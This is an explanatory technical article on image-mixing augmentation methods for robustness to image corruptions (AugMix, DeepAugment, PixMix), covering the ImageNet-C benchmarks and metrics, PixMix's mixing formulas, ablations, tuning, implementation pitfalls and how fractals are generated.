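# PixMix, AugMax and later image-mixing methods: fractals and adversarial mixing weights after AugMix

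## Background: image corruptions, AugMix, DeepAugment and the measures used

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine" to a picture, along with a probability. Developers train the network on labelled photographs. Data augmentation alters these photographs during training but keeps their labels, so that the network trains on more varied input. Mirroring and random cropping are the standard alterations. Classifiers lose much of their accuracy on images with corruptions, which are changes such as noise, blur, fog or compression that no adversary designed. Stronger alterations during training help reduce this loss.

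Several augmentation methods published between 2019 and 2021 work by blending images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph with the original. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also blends in fractals and pictures produced from neural networks. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's alterations but searches for the blending weights that most mislead the classifier. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes photographs through deliberately damaged image-processing networks instead of blending them. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave the best results on corrupted images at the time.

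### Why classifiers trained on clean photographs fail on corrupted ones

ImageNet, for years the standard image-classification dataset, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite figures in the AugMix paper showing that classifiers of 2019 mislabelled 22% of its ordinary test photographs and 64% of corrupted ones. Larger models trained on far more data have narrowed the gap without closing it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a corruption score of 19.6 on ImageNet for its seven-billion-parameter vision model, against 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2 (lower is better). Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families and still found them generally non-robust. An effect like frosted glass cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

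People cope better with distorted images than networks do. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues showed observers in a laboratory each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among 16 everyday categories. They gave three well-known networks the same task. The study covered twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 human trials. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale or recoloured pictures, but people were slightly ahead at low contrast and well ahead on noise, blur and rotation. The networks' mistakes also clustered, with ResNet-152 labelling nearly every picture "bottle" under strong noise. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) had already suggested a possible reason, which is that a network may treat noise as part of the object's texture, while a person sees it as a layer in front of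 the object.

A more general explanation is that ordinary training does not reward robustness. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) points out that photographs contain many statistical regularities that correlate with their labels, and that a network can do very well on clean test images by using regularities that a small corruption destroys. The paper demonstrates this by separating images into low frequencies, which carry broad patches of light and colour, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Networks trained and tested on only the finest detail still classified about half of ImageNet's pictures correctly, although people could hardly make anything out in them. A classifier that relies on such detail has little information left to use when blur removes it or noise obscures it.

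Relying on low frequencies can also make networks less robust. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes networks trained on tasks in which texture determines the label. These networks relied on low-frequency shortcuts, and even the mildest level of fog cut their accuracy by up to 70%. Removing low-frequency components from the images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

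For several years the best-known explanation of the failure was the texture hypothesis, which held that convolutional networks, then the dominant type, recognise a cat more by its fur than by its outline. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) have since corrected it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Earlier experiments had set shape against texture in one hybrid picture. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed the texture away, but only 28% after they cut the picture into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Under the same shuffling, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. Much of the fragility therefore comes from how these networks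 are trained, and the modern recipe includes stronger augmentation.

Training on corrupted images works only narrowly. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on one distortion beats human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which looks much the same to a person.

Yin and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images made networks better on noise and many blurs, which mostly disturb high frequencies, but worse on fog and contrast, which disturb low ones. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes computed to fool the network, had the same effect. In an earlier result that they cite, it lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. Even training on random noise with the same frequency profile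 as fog cut accuracy on the thickest fog from 74% to 46%. AutoAugment, a learned policy that draws on many simple operations, improved accuracy on nearly all corruptions, and Yin and colleagues took this as a sign that augmentation needs variety. AugMix and DeepAugment are two ways to provide that variety.

### How AugMix works

AugMix starts from simple operations: rotating, shifting or shearing a picture, reducing its number of tones (posterizing), inverting its bright pixels (solarizing), and stretching or evening out its tonal range.

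Given a photograph of a dog, AugMix sends three copies through separate chains of one to three operations, chosen at random and applied at random strength. One chain might rotate its copy by 15 degrees and then posterize it, another might only shear its copy, and the last might shift, solarize and equalize its copy. AugMix then averages the three altered copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that sum to one. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution that by default makes every such combination equally likely. Finally, AugMix blends the original back in, with its share drawn from a Beta distribution that is uniform between 0 and 1 by default. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the original's share is 0.4, the finished picture is 40% original, 30% rotated copy, 18% sheared copy and 12% copy from the last chain.

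A single long chain of operations would also produce variety, but it soon degrades the picture until it no longer resembles a photograph. Averaging several short chains with each other and with the original gives variety with less damage. More mixing does not always help, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran AugMix on top of Mixup, which blends two different photographs and their labels, error on corrupted images rose, possibly because some of the blends no longer matched their labels.

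AugMix makes two such pictures from every photograph and ties them to the original with a consistency loss. A loss is the number that training drives down. The usual classification loss applies here to the clean photograph alone. The consistency loss penalises the network for predicting differently on the photograph and its two altered copies. Write p0, p1 and p2 for the network's probabilities on the three pictures and y for the correct label. The total is then

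loss = L(p0, y) + λ × JS(p0; p1; p2)

where L is the classification loss, λ sets the weight of the penalty and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute JS, average the three sets of probabilities into one set M, measure how far each of the three lies from M, and average the three distances. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

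Suppose the network assigns "dog" 90% on the clean photograph and 60% on both altered copies, with the remainder going to "cat". The probability of "dog" in M is then 70%. The three distances, using natural logarithms, are 0.116, 0.023 and 0.023, which average 0.054. With λ at 10, the penalty is 0.54, about five times the classification loss of 0.105, so training strongly favours agreement even though the network has labelled all three pictures correctly. The divergence also has an upper bound, which limits how much one badly garbled copy can contribute.

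Many published AugMix results come from a version without this loss. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out when they compared AugMix with PixMix because it needs at least three times the memory per batch. MosaicML's *AugMix*, the documentation of a training library, gives a similar reason for omitting it. In the original AugMix tests on one network, dropping the loss raised error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 11.2% to 13.1%. A method that beats the reduced version may therefore not beat the full one.

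AugMix leaves out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, as well as all noise and blur, because the test sets contain such corruptions and are meant to measure how a network handles changes it has not seen in training. MosaicML's library includes the first four by default, so a corruption score obtained with it is valid only if the user selects the restricted set of operations.

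### How DeepAugment works

DeepAugment deliberately damages an image-to-image network, meaning one that takes in an image and outputs an image. Hendrycks and colleagues used two existing networks: EDSR, which raises the resolution of images, and CAE, which compresses an image and reconstructs it.

1. Load the trained weights of one network and disturb them with a random selection of crude edits, such as negating weights, setting them to zero or transposing filters.
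2. Pass a training photograph through the disturbed network, and disturb the intermediate signals at random layers as well.
3. Save the distorted picture under the photograph's own label.
4. Go on to the next photograph. With a probability of 5%, reload the clean weights first and draw a new disturbance.
5. Do the same with the other network, then train the classifier on the original photographs and both distorted sets together.

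The distortions depend on the content of each picture and vary far more than rotations do, while the object stays recognisable. For ImageNet, the training set grows from 1.28 million pictures to about 3.84 million, and the extra ones are all saved to disk before training begins. Generating them during training would be awkward, because every picture in a batch that passes through one disturbed network would receive the same distortion.

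A variant called Noise2Net removes that obstacle. It replaces EDSR and CAE with a small, untrained network with random weights, and passes each image in a batch through its own random filters. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Noise2Net did about as well as the original pair of networks. The variety of the distortions therefore seems to matter much more than what EDSR and CAE learned in training.

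### The corrupted test sets

Nearly every score for these methods comes from test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
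- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in total. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images with 10 and 100 classes. Where the corruption allows it, the details vary between images, so each photograph has a different pattern of fog, for example.

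These sets are for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. They also designed four extra corruptions for further experiments, which has led to some disagreement about what ImageNet-C contains. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, counts 19 corruptions and omits severity 5, on the ground that such heavy degradation often hides the object. Its scores are not comparable with scores over 15 corruptions and five severities.

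Computer-generated corruptions may also differ from those in real photographs. To check this for blur, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C's blurs also helped on the real ones, and the models ranked similarly, but the gains were much smaller. AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered a ResNet-50's error from 65% to 45% on the synthetic blurs, and from 58.7% to 51.7% on the real ones. At least for blur, ImageNet-C thus seems useful for comparing methods but poor for predicting how much they will help in practice. The paper has no comparable check for noise, weather or compression. The PixMix paper added a different safeguard, a later set of unfamiliar corruptions called ImageNet-C-bar.

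ImageNet-P, from the same 2019 work as ImageNet-C, tests the consistency of predictions. It turns each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames that change slightly from one to the next, for example by shifting sideways one pixel at a time or gradually brightening. It uses ten kinds of change (two noises, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, shifting, rotation, tilt and scaling). Each frame still clearly shows the same object, so the predicted label should not change. CIFAR-10-P and CIFAR-100-P are the small-image counterparts.

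### Corruption error and robust accuracy

The mean corruption error, or mCE, compares a classifier with AlexNet, a 2012 network that mislabels 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50% of the images with a certain blur, averaged over the five severities, and AlexNet mislabels 80%. The classifier's corruption error for that blur is 50/80, usually written as the percentage 62.5. The mCE is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and a higher score is worse.

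The 80% in this example is realistic. Hendrycks and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 has an error of 64% on zoom blur and a corruption error of 80, so AlexNet's error on zoom blur must be about 80%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error because corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, often hides the object, while a change in brightness seldom does. The division also enlarges differences in error. If AlexNet's error on a corruption is 80%, one percentage point of ordinary error becomes 1.25 points of corruption error, and it becomes more if AlexNet's error is lower.

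A low mCE can come from general accuracy as well as from robustness. Suppose the classifier with 50% error on the blur has 20% error on clean images. The blur raises its error by 30 points and AlexNet's by 36.5 (from 43.5% to 80%). The ratio of these increases is about 82%, much worse than the 62.5% ratio of the raw errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the average of such ratios the relative mCE. By that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets, even though the ordinary mCE fell from 100% to 76.7% for ResNet-50. Papers on augmentation mostly report the ordinary mCE, but a reader can roughly correct for this by checking whether clean error also changed.

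The name "mCE" does not always refer to the same calculation. On the CIFAR sets, researchers often take a plain average of the error over corruptions and severities, without dividing by AlexNet's error. Hendrycks and colleagues call this plain average mCE in the PixMix paper. They also report mCE on ImageNet-C, but those figures are evidently normalised by AlexNet's error, since the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 78.2, close to the 76.7 of Hendrycks and Dietterich. If a classifier has errors of 50% and 70% on two corruptions and AlexNet has 80% on both, the plain average is 60 and the normalised one is 75.

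Wang and colleagues instead report robust accuracy (RA) for AugMax. This is the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions, which equals 100% minus the plain average error. They give AugMix a robust accuracy of 89.01% with a particular network on CIFAR-10-C. That converts to an error of 10.99%, close to the 11.2% that the AugMix paper reports for that type of network.

For ImageNet-C they report both robust accuracy and the usual mCE. They also use Tiny ImageNet-C, a reduced version that had no ready-made AlexNet baseline, so there they divide by the errors of a conventionally trained ResNet-18. That network scores 100 on Tiny ImageNet-C and 87.47 on ImageNet-C. AugMix scores 83.04 on Tiny ImageNet-C and 83.08 on ImageNet-C, but these are improvements of about 17% over different baselines, the ResNet-18 for the first and AlexNet for the second.

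| Source | CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *AugMix* | plain average error | mCE, relative to AlexNet | – |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *PixMix* | plain average error, under the name mCE | mCE, relative to AlexNet | – |
| Wang and colleagues, *AugMax* | robust accuracy | robust accuracy; mCE, relative to AlexNet | robust accuracy; mCE, relative to ResNet-18 |

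The meaning of "mCE" also varies outside this family of methods. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, uses "mCE" for an average over 49 corruptions relative to another reference model.

Even normalised ImageNet-C scores are not exactly comparable across papers. The ordinary ResNet-50, with the same clean error of 23.9%, scores 76.7 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, 78.2 in the PixMix paper and 80.6 in the AugMix paper. These scores differ by almost four points with no change of method, so a gain of one or two points is meaningful only when measured against a baseline from the same paper.

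### Flip rate, calibration error and AUROC

The mean flip rate, or mFR, measures consistency on ImageNet-P. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 pairs of neighbours, so if the predicted label changes in three of them, the flip probability is 10%. Dividing this by AlexNet's flip probability on the same kind of sequence, say 20%, gives a flip rate of 50. The mFR is the average flip rate over the ten kinds of change. Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead of its neighbour.

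The label mFR also covers two scales. The PixMix paper defines it as the flip probability without normalisation, and its CIFAR values (10.7 for the CIFAR-100 baseline) fit that definition. Its ImageNet value for an ordinary ResNet-50, however, is 58.0, close to the 57.2 that the AugMix paper reports after dividing by AlexNet's flip probability, so the ImageNet column is almost certainly normalised. The AugMix paper calls the undivided version mean flip probability. Neither version measures correctness. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a perfect flip rate of zero, so the measure is meaningful only alongside an error rate.

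A classifier assigns a probability, called its confidence, to each label it predicts. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers sort the predictions by confidence, divide them into bins, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The RMS (root-mean-square) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it.

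Suppose there are two equal bins. In one, the classifier is 90% confident and right 80% of the time; in the other, it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, the average of their squares is 0.005, and the square root of that is 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. A simple average of the gaps would be only 5 points, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

A classifier can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, one that guesses at random and assigns equal probability to every label is nearly perfectly calibrated but useless. Measured calibration error also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions into each bin for AugMix, while other researchers divide the confidence scale into 15 equal intervals. With 100 predictions in a bin at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated classifier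 typically shows a gap of 3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy by chance, so very small calibration errors deserve some caution.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates anomalies, pictures that belong to none of the training classes, from normal pictures, which do belong to one. The detector gives every picture an anomaly score, for instance a high score where the classifier's confidence is low. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal picture. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal pictures score 0.6 and 0.2. The anomaly has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.2, and 0.4 against 0.2), so the AUROC is 75%. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. AUROC depends only on the order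 of the scores, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold above which a picture counts as an anomaly, but a high AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise at a particular threshold.

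## How PixMix mixes a training image with fractals

PixMix mixes pictures into a photograph one after another, whereas AugMix averages altered copies of a single photograph. Each round of PixMix adds or multiplies one picture into the current result, with up to four rounds by default. That picture is either an altered copy of the original photograph or a picture from the mixing set, a separate collection of fractals and feature visualizations. A feature visualization is a picture that an optimiser has adjusted until it strongly activates one chosen neuron of a trained network.

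### The algorithm

Hendrycks and colleagues give the procedure as a few lines of simplified code. Its main setting is k, the largest number of mixing rounds. Each time the training program loads a photograph, it crops and mirrors it as usual and then takes these steps:

1. Draw one picture at random from the mixing set.
2. With a probability of 50%, apply one standard operation, such as rotating or posterizing, to the photograph. Otherwise leave it alone.
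3. Choose the number of rounds, with every whole number from 0 to k equally likely.
4. In each round, toss a coin to choose a partner for the image: either a newly altered copy of the original photograph or the picture from the mixing set.
5. Toss another coin between additive and multiplicative mixing, draw two random weights, and combine the image with its partner.
6. After the last round, pass the result to the network under the photograph's own label.

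Step 4 makes each copy from the original photograph rather than the current mixture, so each copy goes through only one operation, however many rounds came before. The simplified code takes one mixing-set picture per photograph, so if several rounds draw on the mixing set, they all use the same fractal with different weights.

The label never changes, because a fractal belongs to none of the classes. A photograph of a dog mixed with a fractal is still labeled "dog", whereas Mixup blends the labels of the two images it combines. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. PixMix has no consistency loss, so only one version of each photograph passes through the network per step, compared with three in the full version of AugMix.

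### What a maximum of four rounds implies

Hendrycks and colleagues set k to 4, so the number of rounds is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, with an average of two. One image in five gets zero rounds, and for half of those the coin toss in step 2 also leaves the photograph unchanged. So 10% of training images get only the usual crop and mirroring.

Many more contain no fractal or visualization. Each round has a 50% chance of using an altered copy instead, so the chance that r rounds all avoid the mixing set is (1/2)^r. The average over the five possible numbers of rounds is

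(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) / 5 = 0.3875

About 39% of the images therefore contain no mixing-set picture. The other 61% contain one, and in 29% of all images it is mixed in two or more times. PixMix makes new random choices each time a photograph comes up, so in 100 passes through the training set, the network trains on a given photograph about ten times unchanged by PixMix and about 61 times with a mixing-set picture mixed in.

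A small change in k shifts these proportions. In *MoireDB*, Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) used the PixMix procedure with their own mixing pictures and described it as having at most five steps. If they mean five mixing rounds, the average number of rounds rises to 2.5, the share of unchanged images falls to 8%, and the share without a mixing-set picture falls to 33%.

### The two mixing formulas

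Hendrycks and colleagues describe the mixing only briefly. Multiplicative mixing resembles a geometric mean, the weights and exponents come from Beta distributions, and the combinations are conic, meaning that the weights are not negative but need not sum to one. The exact rules are in the code. A readable version is in *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, a module of the anomaly-detection library pytorch-ood. The library's developers took or adapted much of the module from the released PixMix code.

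Let x be the brightness of a pixel in the current image and m the brightness of the same pixel in its partner, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With weights a and b, the two operations are

additive: new value = [a(2x − 1) + b(2m − 1) + 1] / 2

multiplicative: new value = (2x)^a × (2m)^b / 2

The program draws a and b once per round and applies them to every pixel and colour channel. The additive formula rescales mid-grey to 0 before weighting it, and the multiplicative formula rescales it to 1 before raising it to a power. A mid-grey partner therefore contributes nothing in either operation, and small weights fade the image towards grey instead of black.

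The weights depend on a second setting, β. Half the time, the program draws a from Beta(β, 1), which favours values near 1, and b from Beta(1, β), which favours values near 0. The other half of the time, it sets a to 1 plus a draw from Beta(1, β), and b to minus another draw from the same distribution. This strengthens the image and subtracts the partner, so the fractal appears as a negative. Because b can be negative, the combinations are not strictly conic.

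Take a bright pixel in a photograph of a dog, with x = 0.8, and a darker pixel in the fractal, with m = 0.3. Suppose the first draw gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.2. The additive formula weights 0.6 and −0.4, which gives 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34, and returns (0.34 + 1)/2 = 0.67. The multiplicative formula gives 1.6^0.7 × 0.6^0.2 / 2, which is 1.390 × 0.903 / 2, or 0.63. Both operations have darkened the pixel. Now suppose the draw comes from the other half, with a = 1.2 and b = −0.3:

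| Weights | Additive result | Multiplicative result |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.7, b = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| a = 1.2, b = −0.3 | 0.92 | 1.02, clipped to 1 |

The dark fractal pixel has now brightened the dog pixel, which an ordinary weighted average cannot do. *S²-FracMix* (2026), for example, blends fractals into selected patches with weights λ and 1 − λ, so every blended pixel lies between the two originals. With 20% fractal, the pixel in the example would be 0.70. PixMix can produce values outside the range from 0.3 to 0.8, and even below 0 (black) or above 1 (white), so the program clips values to between 0 and 1. It must clip after every round because an additive round can produce a negative value, and a later multiplicative round could not raise that value to a fractional power and get a real number.

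With β = 3, a averages 0.75 and b averages 0.25 when the program adds the partner, and they average 1.25 and −0.25 when it subtracts it. Across the two cases, which are equally likely, a averages exactly 1 and b exactly 0 for any β, so before clipping, additive mixing leaves the photograph's contrast unchanged on average. A larger β weakens the mixing because the average size of b is 1/(β + 1), which is 0.25 at β = 3 and 0.20 at β = 4.

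The partner image rarely outweighs the current image. It can do so only in the half of rounds where its weight is positive, and the chance in those rounds is 1 in 20 for β = 3 and 1 in 70 for β = 4, or 2.5% and 0.7% over all rounds. This supports keeping the original label, although several rounds in a row can still hide an object that would stay visible after any single round.

Where the partner is pure black, the code replaces the zero with 10^−37 before raising it to a power, to avoid dividing by zero. With b = 0.25 the result is practically zero and the pixel turns black. With b = −0.25 the result is in the billions, and clipping turns the pixel white. A pixel just one step above black on the usual 256-step scale has a much milder effect, multiplying the photograph's value by 0.30 or 3.4. A mixing set whose pictures have large, perfectly black backgrounds would therefore erase much of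 the photograph in multiplicative rounds, so any new set is worth checking for them.

### Training recipes

Hendrycks and colleagues used one recipe for the small CIFAR images and another for ImageNet:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet 40-4 | ResNet-50, already trained |
| Length of training | 100 epochs | 90 further epochs |
| Maximum rounds, k | 4 | 4 |
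| β | 3 | 4 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Other settings | drop rate 0.3, weight decay 0.0005 | batch size 512 |

Wide ResNet 40-4 is a 40-layer convolutional network whose layers are four times as wide as those in a standard ResNet of that design. An epoch is one pass through the training set. In both recipes, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls to near zero along a cosine curve.

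For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues start from a trained network because methods that make training harder may need more epochs to help. Their baseline apparently did not get the 90 extra epochs, since its clean error of 23.9% is the same as that of the ordinary ResNet-50 in the earlier papers. Cutout, which only blanks out a square of each image, reached the same 22.6% as PixMix in their tests. At least part of the 1.3-point improvement in clean error may therefore come from longer training.

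The released code has one script for CIFAR and another for ImageNet, and each takes the folders with the training images, the corrupted test images and the mixing set. Hendrycks and colleagues' commands for the paper's recipes also include the flag `--all-ops`, which evidently enables all 13 standard operations that pytorch-ood lists as the original ones. Nine are geometric or tonal changes like those in AugMix. The other four are the colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness changes that AugMix leaves out.

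Brightness and contrast are two of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so PixMix does not meet the AugMix paper's standard of testing only on changes not seen in training. The direct effect on the headline comparison is small, since the two corruptions account for about 0.5 of the 5.2 points of mCE by which PixMix beats AugMix on ImageNet. A strict test would still require dropping the flag and retraining.

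### Which parts of the pipeline matter

Hendrycks and colleagues trained three variants on CIFAR-100. The first mixes the photograph only with altered copies of itself, without fractals or feature visualizations. The second mixes it only with images from the mixing set. The third computes new feature visualizations during training from the current state of the network being trained, instead of using existing ones from other networks. The table shows errors in percent, with mCE as a plain average, and lower is better except for AUROC.

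| Variant | Clean error | mCE | Flip rate | Calibration error on corrupted images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and mirroring only | 21.3 | 50.0 | 10.7 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Full PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 89.3 |
| Altered copies only | 19.9 | 34.1 | 6.4 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
| Mixing-set pictures only | 20.6 | 31.1 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 89.7 |
| Visualizations computed during training | 21.1 | 31.4 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 86.7 |

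Leaving out the mixing set severely harms every safety measure relative to full PixMix, as Hendrycks and colleagues conclude, but the variant without fractals still lowers mCE by 15.9 points from the baseline, about four-fifths of the full improvement of 19.5. It also has the lowest clean error in the table. Much of the protection against corruptions thus comes from repeatedly adding and multiplying altered images, whatever their source.

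The mixing set matters more for calibration. Adding it to the altered copies cuts calibration error roughly in half, from 15.5 to 8.1. Using only the mixing set lowers it further, to 6.0, but raises mCE by 0.6 points and flip rate by 0.5 points. For someone who mainly needs trustworthy confidence values, the mixing set alone looks like the better choice, at least on this dataset.

Computing visualizations during training slows it considerably and gives worse calibration and anomaly detection than using ready-made pictures. Its one clear advantage is on adversarial images, where it had an error of 90.6% against 92.9% for full PixMix, but a classifier with an error that high is still a weak defence.

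Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Matsuo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with fractals alone, they got an mCE of 33.3, while Hendrycks and colleagues had reported 32.3. Both groups got 30.3 with feature visualizations alone. A half-point gap between two variants is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Sensitivity to k and β

PixMix needs little tuning. In each cell below, the first number is the clean error on CIFAR-100 and the second is the mCE on its corrupted version.

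| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 20.3 / 31.2 | 20.2 / 30.7 | 20.3 / 30.5 |
| β = 4 | 19.7 / 31.3 | 20.3 / 30.9 | 20.1 / 30.7 |
| β = 5 | 20.2 / 31.6 | 20.0 / 31.1 | 20.1 / 30.8 |

The worst mCE is only 1.1 points above the best, and every setting beats the 35.4 that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for AugMix without its consistency loss. More rounds lower the mCE in every row, and a smaller β, which means stronger mixing, lowers it in every column. The chosen setting has the lowest mCE and is in a corner of the grid, so even stronger mixing might lower the mCE slightly further. Clean error shows no such trend. Its lowest value, 19.7, comes from two rounds at β = 4, but one low value among nine similar ones is weak evidence that this setting is better.

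### Combining PixMix with CutMix

CutMix replaces a patch of one training photograph with a patch from another and weights the two photographs' labels by area. If a quarter of a dog picture now shows a cat, the target becomes 75% dog and 25% cat. PixMix alone leaves the label unchanged, but combining it with CutMix requires these weighted labels.

On CIFAR-100, adding CutMix to PixMix improved calibration most. The calibration error fell from 8.1 to 6.0 on the standard corruptions, from 8.9 to 5.9 on the later set of unfamiliar corruptions, and from 7.0 to 4.4 on clean images. Clean error fell from 20.3% to 19.9%. The mCE rose from 30.5 to 30.9 on the standard corruptions but fell from 36.7 to 35.5 on the unfamiliar ones. Flip rate and AUROC hardly changed. The calibration improvement is somewhat surprising, since CutMix on its own left calibration error on corrupted images at 29.3, close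 to the baseline's 31.2.

Stacking augmentations can make results worse. In *IPMix*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) added Mixup, CutMix and AugMix one after another on CIFAR-100. Mixup alone lowered mCE from 50.0 to 45.9 and calibration error from 14.6 to 10.5. Adding CutMix left mCE about the same but more than doubled calibration error, to 22.7. Adding AugMix as well raised mCE to 50.1, calibration error to 25.6 and clean error to 23.4%, compared with 21.3% for the network without any of the three. They suspect that the combined changes disturb the images too much and that the blended labels no longer fit them. PixMix with CutMix evidently avoids this problem, but adding a third method would need its own test.

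### Signs of a faulty implementation

The quickest check is to look at about a hundred mixed images before training. With k = 4, about 39 should show no trace of the mixing set, including about ten that are plain photographs. The object should remain recognisable in the great majority of the images. The program should display them before normalisation, which shifts and rescales the pixel values to suit the network.

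If images are too washed out to recognise, the contrast is usually shrinking in every round because the programmer left out the half of the draws in which a exceeds 1. At β = 3, the photograph then keeps on average 75% of its contrast after one additive round and 32% after four. A few pale images are normal, since even correct code draws four rounds from the shrinking half about once in 80 images. If most pictures instead look like fractals with a faint object behind them, the two parameters of the Beta distributions are probably in the wrong order, which gives the photograph an average weight of 0.25 and the fractal 0.75.

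Incorrectly scaled pixel values cause different symptoms. If pixel values still run from 0 to 255 when mixing begins, clipping at 1 turns the mixed images almost entirely white. If the program normalises the images before mixing, many values are negative, so multiplicative rounds produce undefined numbers and the training loss soon becomes undefined too.

The pytorch-ood module provides only five of the 13 standard operations, and it passes its severity setting of 3 straight to the image functions without scaling it properly. Rotation is therefore fixed at 3 degrees, and solarizing inverts every pixel brighter than about 3 out of 255, which turns almost the whole picture into a photographic negative. As a result, one in five altered copies is a negative, as are 10% of the starting images. Users of this module should replace the operations with ones that scale the severity properly before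 comparing their results with published scores.

NumPy's random integer function excludes its upper limit, so a programmer who enters k instead of k + 1 gets at most three rounds instead of four. This mistake can't be seen in a single image, and it would be hard to notice in the accuracy results because it raises mCE by only about 0.2 points. Counting the rounds over a few thousand images would reveal it.

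The scores after training can help locate a fault. On CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet 40-4 should reach a clean error near 20.3% and an mCE near 30.5. An mCE near 34 matches the result without fractals, so the mixing set may not be reaching the images, and an mCE near 50 suggests that PixMix is not running at all. On CIFAR-10, the clean error should be near 4.2%. Huang and colleagues got 4.1% with the same network, averaged over three runs. The trained weights that Hendrycks and colleagues released can be used to test the evaluation code separately. If those weights also score badly, the error is in the evaluation, not the mixing.

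## Which pictures to mix in

PixMix can use any collection of pictures as its mixing set. For the default set, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 14,230 fractals from curated collections on the art-sharing site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualizations from the online gallery OpenAI Microscope. The visualizations come from the first layers of several convolutional networks. Neurons in those layers typically respond to edges and simple textures, so most visualizations show fine, repeating patterns instead of objects.

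Fractals make up three quarters of the set. If the program chooses pictures uniformly at random, about 46% of training images contain a fractal and 15% contain a visualization.

### How a formula draws a fractal

A fractal is a shape with similar detail at many scales. A common way to draw one is an iterated function system, which is a handful of rules that each move a point to a new position. A rule consists of six numbers, a to f:

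new x = ax + by + e

new y = cx + dy + f

The program starts at any point. It then picks a rule at random, applies it to the point, and draws a dot where the point lands, repeating these steps many thousands of times. If there are three rules, and each moves the point halfway towards a different corner of a triangle, the dots form a triangle with a triangular hole in the middle, smaller holes in the three triangles around it, and so on. Rules with other numbers produce shapes like ferns or spirals.

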